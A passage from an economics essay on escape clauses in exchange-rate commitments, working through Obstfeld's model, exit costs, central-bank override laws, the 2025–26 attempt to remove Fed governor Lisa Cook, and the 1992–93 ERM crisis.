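Suppose the government lowers the threshold slightly, so that shocks just below ū now permit exit too. This has two effects:

- When one of these shocks occurs, the government can cushion it. The loss in that period falls from α(φ + k + ū)² to α(1 − λ)(φ + k + ū)².
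- Workers expect more depreciation in every period, so wages rise whether or not the government uses the exit.

The best threshold is the point at which the two effects balance. If the gain from cushioning is larger, the clause is too strict. If the harm from higher expected depreciation is larger, it is too loose. For a clause that permits only devaluation, the balance simplifies to:

φ + k + ū = 2k/(1 − λp)

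The left side is the employment gap at which the government should be allowed to leave. It is always more than twice the standing shortfall, because p and λ are positive. The gap should be larger when k is larger, because a more tempted government needs a stricter clause.

The same reasoning gives a simple test of whether a rigid peg should have any exit. Suppose a country may exit only after the worst possible shock, which has size μ and a tiny probability. The cushioning is worth αλ(k + μ)² when the shock occurs. The prospect of exit raises expected depreciation by λ(k + μ) times the probability of the shock, and each unit of expected depreciation does 2αk of harm. The benefit outweighs the harm if k + μ exceeds 2k, so the exit improves on a rigid peg whenever the worst shock, μ, is larger than the standing shortfall, k. Few countries would fail that test, but the result holds only if the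 clause stays limited to the worst cases.

A limited exit also curbs the inflation bias. Under pure discretion, expected depreciation would have no limit if the government put no weight on inflation. With an escape clause, it stays finite even then, because workers know that the exchange rate will hold in at least some circumstances.

### A worked example

In Obstfeld's first example, α is 3, λ is 0.5 and k is 0.0075, or 0.75 percent. Shocks lie between −0.03 and 0.03. Small ones are the most common, and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at either end, which gives a standard deviation σ of 0.0122, or 1.22 percent.

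The best threshold is a shock of 0.63 percent. Shocks reach or exceed that size in 31.2 percent of periods on average, and the government then devalues by an average of about 1.3 percent. Expected depreciation is 0.4 percent per period, compared with 0.75 percent under discretion. When the peg holds, real wages are 0.4 percent higher than they would be under a rigid peg.

Obstfeld measures a regime's loss by how much the standard deviation of shocks would have to rise before a government that could commit itself fully at no cost did as badly. In squared percentage points, the expected loss under full commitment is 1.69 + 1.5σ², or 3.94, where σ is the standard deviation of the shocks. Under the best escape clause it is 5.24. The loss under full commitment would reach 5.24 if the standard deviation rose from 1.22 percent to 1.54 percent. This is an increase of 25.6 percent, so the best clause's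 loss on Obstfeld's measure is 25.6 percent.

By this measure, the loss is 32.3 percent under discretion and 41.4 percent under a fixed rate. Obstfeld's formulas also give the results for other thresholds in the same economy:

| Government may devalue if the shock is at least | Chance of exit | Expected depreciation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3% (pure discretion) | 100% | 0.75% | 32.3% |
| −1% | 78% | 0.78% | 35.9% |
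| 0% | 50% | 0.58% | 28.0% |
| 0.63% (best clause) | 31% | 0.40% | 25.6% |
| 1% | 22% | 0.30% | 26.4% |
| 2% | 6% | 0.09% | 34.6% |
| Never (fixed rate) | 0% | 0% | 41.4% |

The clause beats discretion by a fairly small margin, cutting the expected loss from 5.63 to 5.24 squared percentage points, or by about 7 percent. The gain over a fixed rate is about twice as large. Small errors in the threshold do little damage, since a threshold of 1 percent is almost as good as the best one. But if the clause is reserved for shocks of 2 percent or more, it does worse than discretion, though still better than a fixed rate.

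A very loose clause can also be worse than no rule. With a threshold of −1 percent, the government must hold the rate only when the shock is unusually good. Under discretion it would revalue after the best of those shocks, and the prospect of revaluation would lower expected depreciation. The clause forbids those revaluations but still allows almost every devaluation. Workers therefore expect slightly more depreciation than under discretion, and the government has less freedom to respond to shocks.

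The escape clause would work better if it also let the government revalue after good shocks. With limits at about −0.97 and 0.97 percent, it would reduce the loss to about 15 percent. Expected depreciation would be only 0.22 percent, because some exits would strengthen the currency. But workers would have to believe that the government would revalue, and governments have usually been much more willing to devalue, since a stronger currency hurts exporters.

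Flood and Isard also allow overrides in both directions. In their model, a rule with overrides beats discretion even when shocks are very large compared with the temptation to inflate, but the plain rule is best if the temptation is strong or the shocks are small. When only devaluation is possible, discretion can be better than any escape clause, because the clause prevents the government from responding to good shocks and there may be little inflation bias to reduce.

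The ranking of the two simpler regimes is sensitive to λ. In the example, discretion beats the fixed rate because σ² is 1.5 and k²/(1 − λ) is 1.125, both in squared percentage points. If λ were 0.74, with everything else unchanged, k²/(1 − λ) would be about 2.2 and the fixed rate would be better. Both this value of λ and the one in the example come from Obstfeld's thought experiment about a determined opponent of inflation. A country would struggle to measure its own λ accurately enough to know which regime was better.

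### One shock, no reputation and a rule that enforces itself

The model has a single kind of shock, and this period's shock gives no information about the next, whereas real recessions last. If shocks persisted, workers would expect more depreciation after a bad period and ask for higher wages when employment was already weak. The best threshold would then depend on the previous shock, which would make the clause harder to write and to check. Flood and Isard add a second disturbance, in the link between money growth and inflation. A noisier link favors discretion over a fixed money rule, because a government with discretion can correct for the noise.

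An exit in this model is a realignment, so the results don't carry over directly to the wartime suspensions of the gold standard. The promise to restore the old parity probably made a suspension less damaging than a realignment of the same size.

Obstfeld's model also leaves out reputation, so devaluing now has no consequences for the government in later periods. If workers responded to past devaluations by demanding higher wages, even a government with discretion might avoid devaluing, so the model may exaggerate the inflation bias. The model also assumes that the government chooses its rule before it knows anything about future shocks. A real government that expects a recession next year has a reason to propose a looser clause today.

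The most serious limitation is that the binding clause is assumed to be self-enforcing. Obstfeld admits this may seem artificial, since a government that could bind itself to a threshold could also bind itself to a better policy, such as holding the rate fixed for small shocks and following the full-commitment formula for large ones. He uses the binding clause as a benchmark for the exits governments actually have.

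In the remaining circumstances, the government has a strong reason to disobey. In the worked example, the employment gap in a period without a shock is 1.15 percent, which combines the standing shortfall with the effect of the wages workers demanded in case of a devaluation. The government could halve that period's loss by devaluing about 0.6 percent, but the clause forbids this because no shock has exceeded the threshold.

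*Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) relaxes the assumption of perfect enforcement and studies a government that can always break its deficit limit and faces only a limited penalty. Under certain conditions on the distribution of shocks, the best rule is a fixed limit with the largest available penalty for any breach, however small. The rule should let the government break the limit after very large shocks only if the available penalties are weak and such shocks are rare. When penalties are weak, the government will respect a limit in a disaster only if the limit is loose, and a loose limit does little in ordinary years. If disasters are rare, society does better to keep the limit tight and accept an occasional breach. The government then exits when it prefers the penalty to the limit. Obstfeld's proposed replacement for the binding clause works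 the same way, by penalizing the policymaker for each realignment.

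## Making exit costly for those who choose it

Under a discretionary escape clause, the government may devalue whenever it likes but pays an exit cost, c, each time. Obstfeld was thinking of the European Monetary System, whose members presumably lost political standing when they realigned. He asked whether such a cost could make a government act as it would under the best binding clause.

### When the government chooses to leave

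After workers and firms have agreed on wages and a shock has hit, the government weighs the gain from devaluing against the exit cost. Devaluing removes a share λ of the loss α(k + u + φ)², so the government devalues when:

αλ(k + u + φ)² ≥ c

The left side grows with the shock, u, so the government has a threshold even though no law specifies one. To make this threshold equal the best one, ū, society sets c to the value of the left side when u = ū and φ is the depreciation that workers expect under the best clause.

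In Obstfeld's first example, k is 0.75 percent, ū is 0.63 percent and φ is 0.40 percent, so the employment gap is 1.78 percent. With αλ at 1.5, the right exit cost is about 4.75 squared percentage points, almost as much as the whole expected loss in an average period. Without a shock, the government would gain only about 2.0 by devaluing, so it holds the parity. After a shock of 1 percent it would gain about 6.9, so it devalues. The exit cost works as intended in this example. In other economies, even a correctly set cost can fail because workers' expectations can push the government into devaluing.

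### Who has to pay

The exit cost must fall on the policymaker alone. In Obstfeld's example, a minister who devalues takes a salary cut, and the money goes into the government budget. Taxpayers gain what the minister loses, so the penalty discourages devaluation without making the country poorer.

Suppose instead that each devaluation did 4.75 points of damage to everybody, perhaps by disrupting trade. The government would still use the same threshold, because it cares about its citizens' losses. It would devalue in 31 percent of periods, so the damage would add about 1.5 points to the average loss, raising it from 5.24 to 6.72. That is worse than both discretion (5.63) and a rigid peg (6.19).

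Making devaluation harmful to society as a whole also fails to correct the government's mistake. When the government decides whether to devalue, it ignores the higher wages that workers demanded because they knew it might. If devaluation does general damage, society wants fewer devaluations, but the government still ignores those wages and devalues too readily. Only a private penalty on the government can close the gap between what it wants at that moment and what society would have chosen beforehand.

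### A central banker the government can overrule

A government can also change who makes the decision. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed that it appoint an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, and let that person set monetary policy without interference.

In Obstfeld's example, the government would offset half of any employment gap. A banker who gives inflation three times as much weight would offset only a quarter. Workers know this and ask for smaller wage rises, so the inflation bias falls from 0.75 to 0.25 percent and the expected loss from 5.63 to 4.69. Haldane (1995), in *Rules, Discretion and the United Kingdom's New Monetary Framework*, explains why some strictness helps. The government's response to shocks was already the best, so a slightly weaker response does very little harm, while the fall in the inflation bias brings an immediate benefit.

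Too much strictness is harmful. A central banker who cared only about inflation would never let the currency fall, in effect creating a rigid peg. *Optimal Commitment in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger and Schaling, 1995) finds that central banks should be more independent where unemployment is naturally higher and society is less averse to inflation, and less independent where productivity shocks are larger. This agrees with Obstfeld's comparison of a fixed rate and discretion.

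The weakness of Rogoff's banker is that nobody can intervene in a disaster. In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann added a power to overrule the banker at a cost. In Lohmann's model, events happen in this order:

1. The government appoints a strict central banker and fixes the exit cost it will bear for overruling that person.
2. Workers and firms agree on wages.
3. A shock hits, and both the banker and the government observe it.
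4. The banker chooses a policy.
5. The government accepts the policy, or pays the exit cost and chooses its own.

The banker thinks ahead to step 5. In Obstfeld's notation, let g be the employment gap before anybody acts, which is k + u + φ. The government would like a depreciation of λg. If the banker chooses x instead, the government's extra loss is (α + θ)(λg − x)², and it overrules the banker only if this is larger than c. The banker is therefore safe as long as x is within s of what the government wants, where:

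s = √(c / (α + θ))

Suppose c is 1.5 in the same example, where α and θ are both 3. Then s is 0.5 percentage points. Workers expect a depreciation of 0.30 percent, and the banker responds to shocks as follows:

| Shock | What the government would choose | What the banker would choose if nobody could intervene | What the banker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 1% | 1.03% | 0.51% | 0.53% |
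| 2% | 1.53% | 0.76% | 1.03% |
| 3% | 2.03% | 1.01% | 1.53% |

The banker can ignore the government's wishes when a shock is no larger than about 0.95 percent. After a larger shock, the banker moves policy toward what the government wants, just far enough that overruling would leave the government no better off. The power to overrule therefore changes policy in 23 percent of periods, even though the government never uses it.

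The override reduces the expected loss only from 4.69 to 4.59, and a slightly less strict banker whom nobody could overrule would bring it to 4.60. The gain is small because no shock in this example exceeds 3 percent. If a 10 percent shock came that nobody had allowed for, the strict banker would let the currency fall by 2.8 percent when the government wanted 5.5 percent, which would add about 46 points to society's loss. With an override, the extra loss can't exceed the exit cost of 1.5 points. The override is mainly insurance against rare disasters, and workers demand slightly higher wages in every period because they expect the banker to give way sometimes.

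In Lohmann's model, the best exit cost is positive but not prohibitive. If overruling the banker cost nothing, the government would do it every time, and there would be no point in appointing a strict one. If the cost were prohibitive, the government would never overrule the banker, as in Rogoff's model.

### Override powers in law

Several countries have given governments a legal power of this kind, most of them before Lohmann's model existed.

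| Law | When the government may use the power | Procedure and publicity | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Reserve Bank Act 1959 | It disagrees with the bank's board and the two cannot settle the matter | A formal order. The government takes responsibility and gives Parliament the order, its reasons and the board's own statement | None fixed |
| Canada, Bank of Canada Act, as amended in 1967 | It disagrees with the governor after consultation | A written directive in specific terms, which the government must publish and put before Parliament | Stated in the directive |
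| New Zealand, Reserve Bank Act 1989 | It wants the bank to pursue an aim other than stable prices | A formal order, which the government must publish and put before Parliament | Up to 12 months |
| United Kingdom, Bank of England Act 1998 | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | A Treasury order after consulting the governor. It lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it | Three months |

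These laws discourage exit through publicity rather than fines or salary cuts. A minister has to tell voters and lenders that the government is setting aside the central bank's judgement, and the governor may resign in protest. In Australia the minister must also publish the board's side of the argument.

The British power is closest to an escape clause, because it requires an emergency and expires by itself. Canadian and Australian ministers need only disagree with the central bank, so those countries rely more on publicity to deter ministers from using the power. New Zealand had two kinds of exit. The government held the override listed in the table, while separate escape clauses for "significant" shocks excused the central bank when something like a natural disaster made it miss its inflation target. Haldane compares Lohmann's design with the escape clauses.

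Canada adopted the power to issue directives to its central bank after a crisis in 1961, when the government had no such power. The government fell out with the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, and tried to remove him with a bill declaring his post vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could give the bank a public instruction and that a governor who could not accept it should resign. With a directive, the two sides can argue about the policy instead of the governor's character.

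None of the four governments used its power in the financial crisis of 2008, the pandemic of 2020 or the inflation that followed. Lohmann's model predicts this, but it is weak evidence for the model, because a power that was too hard to use would also go unused. In 2008 and 2020, the central banks also cut interest rates sharply on their own, because they expected weak demand to hold inflation down and so wanted the same thing as their governments. A better test would be a severe recession with high inflation.

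British experience before 1998 suggests that publicity alone does not always stop a government. At the time, the Chancellor of the Exchequer set interest rates after taking advice from the Bank of England, and from April 1994 the Treasury published the minutes of their monthly meetings after a delay. Haldane thought this made it much harder for the government to surprise the public with inflation. Yet in May 1995 the Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, refused the Bank's request for a rate rise, knowing the minutes would show his refusal. Clarke was using a power he already held, which is easier to defend than taking back a power given away.

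Australia came close to abolishing its government's power to overrule the central bank. An independent review in 2023 recommended repeal to strengthen the bank's independence, and the government included repeal in a bill. Former treasurers from both main parties objected that an elected government needs a last resort. In September 2024 the Greens asked the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, to use the power to cut interest rates, and he refused. The reform that Parliament passed that November kept the power. Repeal would have made exit harder but still possible, because a later government would have needed an Act of Parliament to overrule the bank instead of a public order.

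### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The US president has no legal power to overrule an interest-rate decision, so a president who wants lower rates has to persuade Federal Reserve officials or replace them. The seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors serve fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them early only "for cause". This phrase works as an escape clause in a commitment to keep politicians away from monetary policy. The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) traces that commitment to the Revolutionary War, when Congress had made its currency worthless by printing too much and saw that it had to restrain itself.

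On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency published a letter accusing Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. It alleged that in 2021, before joining the Board, she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence. Within half an hour President Donald Trump demanded that she resign, and on 25 August he announced that he was firing her. No president had tried to fire a governor before. Cook denies the charge and argues that Trump wants to force the central bank to lower interest rates. In September a district court ruled that she could stay in office during her lawsuit.

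The Supreme Court left that order in force on 29 June 2026, by five votes to four. The government had argued that courts could not review the president's view of what counts as cause. The majority held that they can, and that cause must be substantial, judged partly by how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's work. It did not fully define cause or decide whether the allegations against Cook are true. It ruled against the government because the president had skipped the required procedure, under which a governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so.

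On the same day, the Court struck down protection from dismissal for members of another agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents can dismiss senior executive officials at will. It adds that Congress could list the permitted causes for removing governors, spell out the procedure or abolish their protection.

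The ruling made removal slower and riskier for the president, but the Court said he could try again. In October Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" into the allegations (Rugaber 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose for their posts (ABC News 2026, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*). On 17 November Cook's lawyer released a letter declining to attend the White House hearing and calling its outcome predetermined. Officials had already warned that they might proceed without Cook and hold her absence against her.

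Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) dates the hearing to 14 December. Both sides have asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit, as Raw Story reported in *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). In early December 2026, Cook was still a governor, and no court had made a final ruling on whether there was cause to remove her.

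A power to remove officials is a poor substitute for Lohmann's override. The override responds to an economic shock that both sides can see, and it changes one decision. Removal for cause depends on a person's conduct, and an accusation can come whatever the state of the economy. The Supreme Court warned that if the standard for cause were low, any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext, and governors would have this in mind when they voted. In Lohmann's model, too, a low exit cost means that a banker who wants to avoid intervention has to stay close to the government's wishes even in ordinary times.

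Some power of removal is necessary, because independence should not protect a governor who has committed a serious fraud. But the president both brings the charge and stands to gain from the vacancy. A committee of his own appointees does little to correct this conflict of interest, so the main check is the court that reviews the committee's findings. Removing one governor would change only one of the twelve votes on interest rates, but it would also show the others how much, or how little, the president had lost by doing it.

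### When the exit cost is wrong

Obstfeld thought that nobody knew enough about the economy to set the right exit cost with any accuracy. His own first example suggests how much a mistake matters:

| Exit cost | How often the government devalues | Expected depreciation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the right size (2.4) | 53% of periods | 0.61% | 5.42 |
| Right size (4.75) | 31% | 0.40% | 5.24 |
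| Twice the right size (9.5) | 11% | 0.16% | 5.53 |
| Prohibitive | Never | 0% | 6.19 |

Discretion has a loss of 5.63, so halving the exit cost removes almost half of the clause's advantage over discretion, and doubling it removes about three-quarters. The clause tolerates these errors fairly well, but in this example the temptation to devalue is mild and each exit cost has only one possible outcome.

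The economist Carl Walsh proposed a penalty that rises with inflation instead of a fixed charge for leaving. In Obstfeld's model the right rate is 2αk, or 4.5 points for every percentage point of depreciation in the example. The policymaker then stops trying to remove the persistent employment shortfall but still responds fully to shocks, so the loss falls to 3.94, the same as under full commitment. Twelfth-century merchants in France, Aragon and Catalonia similarly made financial contracts with their rulers to discourage them from debasing the coinage.

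New Zealand considered linking the central bank governor's pay to inflation, and fixed the bank's budget in money terms so that inflation would erode it. But Haldane doubts that anyone could work out how much salary to deduct for each point of inflation, and the calculation is harder when the penalty is lost prestige. He also points out that a government that can't be trusted to keep inflation low may not be trusted to enforce a penalty for high inflation either.

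A change of leaders can also make exit politically easier or harder. Devaluing humiliates a minister who has promised for years to defend a parity, while a successor can blame the previous government. Sweden's Social Democrats devalued the krona by 16 percent within days of taking office in October 1982. Britain's new Labour government, by contrast, kept the pound at $2.80 in 1964, partly because Labour had devalued in 1949 and did not want to become known as the party of devaluation.

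Suppose the exit cost in the example halves when a new government takes office. Before workers notice, the threshold drops from a shock of 0.63 percent to about 0.11 percent, and the chance of a devaluation rises from 31 to 46 percent. Once workers notice, they ask for higher wages, which widens the employment gap and raises the chance to 53 percent.

A central banker in Lohmann's model faces a similar risk, because the banker must know what the government will tolerate to avoid being overruled. If the cost of overruling fell by half and the banker did not realise it, the government would overrule the banker after any shock above about 0.36 percent. The government could then start to make frequent use of a power it had not used for decades, without any change in the law.

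## How an exit can leave a country worse off than a rigid peg

Even with an exit cost of the right size, a country can end up much worse off than if it had no exit at all. Obstfeld's main finding is that the same exit cost can lead to two or three different outcomes, depending on what workers expect when they agree on wages. Each outcome is an equilibrium, because the government does what workers expected and nobody has a reason to act differently.

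### How expecting a devaluation can bring it about

Suppose a country's standing employment shortfall, k, is 1.5 percent, its government's readiness to accommodate, λ, is 0.9, and society sets the exit cost to suit the best escape clause. The government then finds it worthwhile to devalue once the employment gap reaches about 3.42 percent.

Suppose workers expect an average depreciation of 0.48 percent. Adding the shortfall gives a gap of 1.98 percent before any shock, so the government devalues only after a shock of at least 1.44 percent. Shocks that large occur in 13.5 percent of periods, and the government then devalues by about 3.5 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives an average depreciation of 0.48 percent, which matches what workers expected.

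Now suppose workers expect 1.75 percent. The gap before any shock is 3.25 percent, and a shock of only 0.17 percent is enough to make the government devalue. It does so in 44.6 percent of periods, by about 3.9 percent on average, which averages 1.75 percent across all periods. These workers are also right, although the economy, the government and the exit cost are the same as before.

A shift from low to high expectations feeds on itself:

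1. Workers think devaluation has become more likely and ask for higher wages.
2. Firms hire fewer people at those wages, so the employment gap widens.
3. A smaller shock now makes devaluation worth its exit cost.
4. The government devalues more often, as workers expected.

The government would like to promise that it won't respond to higher wages, but once workers have those wages, it prefers devaluation to unemployment.

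The loop isn't always strong enough to create a second equilibrium. When workers expect 1 percentage point more depreciation, the shock needed for exit falls by 1 point. A second equilibrium can exist only if, over some range, this lower threshold raises average depreciation by at least 1 point. In Obstfeld's first example, where k is 0.75 percent and λ is 0.5, it never raises average depreciation by more than about 0.3 points, so there is only one equilibrium.

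### Good and bad equilibria compared

Obstfeld's other three examples have more than one. The losses in the table are again the percentage rise in the standard deviation of shocks that would make a fully committed government do as badly. Obstfeld writes 136.5 percent as 1.365.

| k | λ | Equilibrium | Chance of devaluation | Expected depreciation | Loss | Loss under a rigid peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
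| 0.75% | 0.9 | Good | 35% | 0.96% | 136.5% | 216.2% |
| | | Bad | 52% | 1.5% | 150.4% | 216.2% |
| 1.5% | 0.9 | Good | 13.5% | 0.48% | 190.2% | 216.2% |
| | | Bad | 44.6% | 1.75% | 265.3% | 216.2% |
| 1.5% | 0.75 | Good | 13.3% | 0.39% | 86.7% | 100% |
| | | Bad | 83% | 3.0% | 240.2% | 100% |
| | | Worst | 99% | 4.4% | 329.1% | 100% |

With the smaller shortfall, both equilibria are better than a rigid peg, because this government cares so much about jobs that cushioning more shocks makes up for most of the extra inflation. Doubling the shortfall makes the bad equilibrium worse than a rigid peg. Reducing λ to 0.75 produces three equilibria, and in the worst one the government almost always devalues, even though a lower λ makes it less willing to accommodate.

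The value of an exit therefore depends on how likely the bad outcomes are. With k at 1.5 percent and λ at 0.9, the expected loss in squared percentage points is 10.5 in the good equilibrium, 12.8 in the bad one and 11.25 under a rigid peg. The exit is better than the rigid peg if the chance of the bad equilibrium is below about a third. With λ at 0.75, the rigid peg is better even if that chance is only 6 percent. Obstfeld suggests fixing the rate irrevocably if the risk is substantial, perhaps by making the exit cost prohibitive.

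Obstfeld's formulas allow an even worse outcome, which he does not list, in the two examples with λ at 0.9. If workers expect a devaluation in every period, they raise wages so far that the government devalues whatever the shock, despite the exit cost. When k is 0.75 percent, inflation is then 6.75 percent per period and the loss is 489.5 percent, the same as under discretion.

These examples don't describe every government. Obstfeld's thought experiment about a determined opponent of inflation gave a λ of about 0.74, close to the value in the last example, but it assumed no standing shortfall. If that shortfall, k, is 1.5 percent, the same behaviour implies a λ of about 0.43, and the model has only one equilibrium. The danger is greatest for a government that badly wants to reduce unemployment and has a large standing shortfall, but such a government also gains the most from a binding commitment.

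The model doesn't determine which equilibrium a country will end up in. In Obstfeld (1994), *The Logic of Currency Crises*, a similar economy has one equilibrium with expected depreciation of 1.23 percent per period and about a one-third chance of devaluation, and another with expected depreciation of 5.71 percent and about a nine-tenths chance. Any random event that changes expectations could move the country between them.

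### Damage while the parity holds

Any exit does some harm in periods when the government does not devalue, and the harm is much greater in a bad equilibrium. With λ at 0.9 and k at 1.5 percent, the parity holds in 55 percent of periods in the bad equilibrium, but workers have raised their wages by 1.75 percent to protect themselves against a devaluation. In a period with no shock, the employment gap is 3.25 percent, compared with 1.5 percent under a rigid peg, and the loss is almost five times as large.

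Borrowers suffer in a similar way. Lenders who fear devaluation charge higher interest, and borrowers must pay that interest in full if the currency holds its value. Obstfeld thought Italy at the end of the 1980s was probably an example.

After the same shock, a devaluation is larger in the bad equilibrium than in the good one, but it does not fully offset the higher wages. Employment is therefore lower in the bad equilibrium whether the government devalues or holds the parity. Average employment is still the same in both equilibria because the government devalues more often in the bad one.

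### The European crisis of 1992 and 1993

Wages take months to respond to fears of devaluation, but interest rates can respond within a day. Obstfeld's 1994 paper describes a version of the loop that runs through government debt. If lenders expect devaluation, they charge more to renew short-term loans. The government then owes more in its own currency and has more to gain by reducing the value of that debt. Long-term debt makes this less likely, because its interest rate is already set and the government has less to renew during a panic.

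The European Monetary System's Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) soon provided a test. Its members had gone more than five years without a devaluation, and most had abolished controls on moving money abroad. On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which set out the steps toward a single European currency. Investors began to doubt that the plan would survive, and by late summer they were selling several currencies heavily.

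On 16 September the Bank of England reportedly spent up to $20 billion, half its reserves, to support the pound. It raised its interest rate from 10 to 12 percent and announced a further rise to 15 percent, but Britain left the ERM that evening and Italy followed during the night. Sweden, which had pegged its currency to a basket of European ones without joining the ERM, raised its overnight rate to 500 percent a year and kept the peg until 19 November. Svensson (1993), in *Fixed Exchange Rates as a Means to Price Stability*, counted eleven currencies that had come under attack by the following spring, of which only the Belgian, French and Danish had neither floated nor devalued. In August 1993 ministers widened the band for most ERM currencies from 2.25 to 15 percent either side of parity.

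#### Expectations or economic weakness?

The strongest evidence that the attacks were self-fulfilling comes from the Maastricht Treaty. A country had to keep its currency within the ERM's bands without severe tensions for at least two years before it could join the single currency. Eichengreen and Wyplosz argue in *The Unstable EMS* (1993) that this gave governments a reason to keep interest rates high, but only while they were still in the ERM. If speculators forced a country out, it might lose its chance to qualify and would have less reason to keep rates high. Britain halved its interest rate after leaving, under the same government and Chancellor. This fits the theory, but a government that was about to give up anyway might have done the same.

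Most of the countries also had real economic problems. Germany had borrowed heavily to pay for reunification, and its central bank raised interest rates to control inflation. Other members had to keep their rates high to hold their parities, even where unemployment was rising. Svensson points to several years of high inflation in Italy, Spain, Portugal, Finland and Sweden, which had made their goods expensive compared with German ones. Eichengreen and Wyplosz found little evidence of a similar loss of competitiveness in ERM countries other than Italy.

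If these problems had made devaluation inevitable, investors should have demanded steadily higher interest on the weak currencies. Rose and Svensson, in *European Exchange Rate Credibility Before the Fall*, found few signs of this before late August 1992. Obstfeld calculated that a German investor who held one-month pound deposits from October 1990 to October 1992 earned 1.67 percent a year in marks, compared with 9.56 percent on mark deposits. Investors had evidently not charged enough for the risk. They may have thought a bad equilibrium possible but unlikely, or misjudged the British economy.

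More recent work makes the crisis look less sudden. In *Imported or home grown?*, Naef and Eichengreen (2022) used central banks' records to build a daily index of the pressure on each currency. They emphasise the weak dollar, because investors who sold dollars often bought marks, pushing the mark up against other European currencies. An earlier summary of the research, *Imported or Home Grown?* (2020), reports that pressure was building well before the Danish vote and that, three decades later, economists still disagree about what caused the crisis.

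Obstfeld argues that expectations and economic weakness both matter. In his models, weakness determines whether a bad equilibrium exists, and expectations determine whether the country ends up in it. This is persuasive as theory but hard to test, because either could explain an attack on a weak currency. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the pound if investors had stayed calm.

The crisis is better evidence for the general loop than for the version that works through wages. Obstfeld (1995) explains in *International Currency Experience* that Britain feared the effect of higher interest rates on mortgages, Sweden feared for its troubled banks, and Italy had a large short-term debt to renew. In each country, expecting a devaluation made it harder to avoid one.

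The exit cost also changed during the crisis. Sweden had defended its parity partly to show that it was fit to join the European Community. After Britain and Italy left the ERM, leaving a peg looked less disgraceful, and Sweden had less to prove by keeping its own. One country's exit can therefore lower the exit cost for the next. Neither a fixed salary cut nor Obstfeld's one-country model captures this effect.

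### Could private information leave only one equilibrium?

Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, challenge the idea that chance decides between a calm outcome and an attack. In their model, speculators decide whether to sell a currency, and the government then decides whether to defend it. The economy can be in one of three conditions:

- It is so weak that the government will abandon the peg even if nobody attacks.
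- It is strong enough to survive if few speculators attack, but not if all of them do.
- It is so strong that the currency would hardly fall without the peg, so an attack would not cover its costs.

If every speculator knows the exact state of the economy, and knows that the others know it too, both calm and attack are possible in the middle condition. Morris and Shin instead give each speculator a slightly different estimate. Speculators who think the economy is very weak will sell whatever they expect others to do. Someone who thinks it is slightly stronger knows that others probably have lower estimates and will sell, so selling becomes attractive for this person too. The same reasoning works in reverse, starting from speculators who think the economy is very strong. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single level of economic strength, below which the peg falls and above which it survives.

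A tiny amount of uncertainty is enough for this result, because the result depends on whether speculators can be sure of one another's beliefs. Everybody may know that a currency is sound without knowing that everybody else knows it. *Speculative attacks* extends the result to a broader class of probability distributions. It also allows for sunspots, which are random events that don't affect the economy but that speculators might treat as a signal to sell.

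A single equilibrium can still be bad. In Morris and Shin's model, some pegs fall that would have survived without an attack, so speculators' beliefs about one another still do harm. But the outcome becomes predictable, which makes it possible to compare policies. For example, a tax on currency trades makes attacks more expensive and therefore less likely.

Morris and Shin also recommend clear public announcements, so that everyone knows that everyone has heard the same news. This works if the news is that the economy is too strong to attack. If the economy is in the middle condition, an announcement that removed all uncertainty would bring back both equilibria.

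Morris and Shin's argument doesn't apply directly to Obstfeld's wage model, in which workers and firms all have the same accurate information about the government's aims and agree on wages before the shock arrives. If workers' estimates of the exit cost differed slightly, one equilibrium might disappear, but Morris and Shin studied speculators and did not show this. Their argument is therefore strongest for a crisis like that of September 1992 and weaker for a country where wages have been too high for years.

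### Can reputation prevent a bad equilibrium?

Obstfeld's model leaves out reputation, which might help a government escape high expectations of depreciation. Workers who knew that the government wanted to protect its reputation would expect less depreciation. A government could also hold the parity through a painful recession to show that it is tougher than people thought.

But reputation depends on expectations too, so it can't reliably rule out the bad outcome. Gabriel De Kock and Vittorio Grilli, whose work Obstfeld cites, modelled the loss of credibility after a devaluation and still found that several equilibria were possible. Sweden's government thought that giving up the peg would damage its long-term credibility, and in September 1992 it accepted extreme interest rates to keep it. The defence succeeded, but when investors attacked again two months later, the government was no longer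 willing to repeat it. The first defence had shown the government's determination, but it had also used up much of the public's tolerance for high interest rates.

### Why a gold suspension is different

After a realignment, nothing pulls the currency back to its old parity. The new parity becomes the starting point for the next round of wage setting, and workers have to guess when the government will devalue again. Under a gold suspension, by contrast, people who trust the government expect the currency to recover after it falls.

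Suppose a government suspends convertibility, and everyone is certain that the old parity will return in two years. If investors want an extra 3 percent a year to hold the currency until then, it can fall by only about 6 percent, because at any lower price people would buy it. Workers who expect the old parity to return also expect prices to fall, so they have less reason to ask for higher wages. The expected return to parity therefore counteracts the loop in Obstfeld's model.

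This protection depends on how much investors trust the promise to return. If they see even odds that the currency will instead stay 30 percent below the old parity, it can fall by about 20 percent immediately. A deeper fall is harder to reverse, because wages and prices may rise in the meantime and then have to come down again. That makes the return more painful and gives people more reason to doubt it, so a suspension can also create self-fulfilling doubts.

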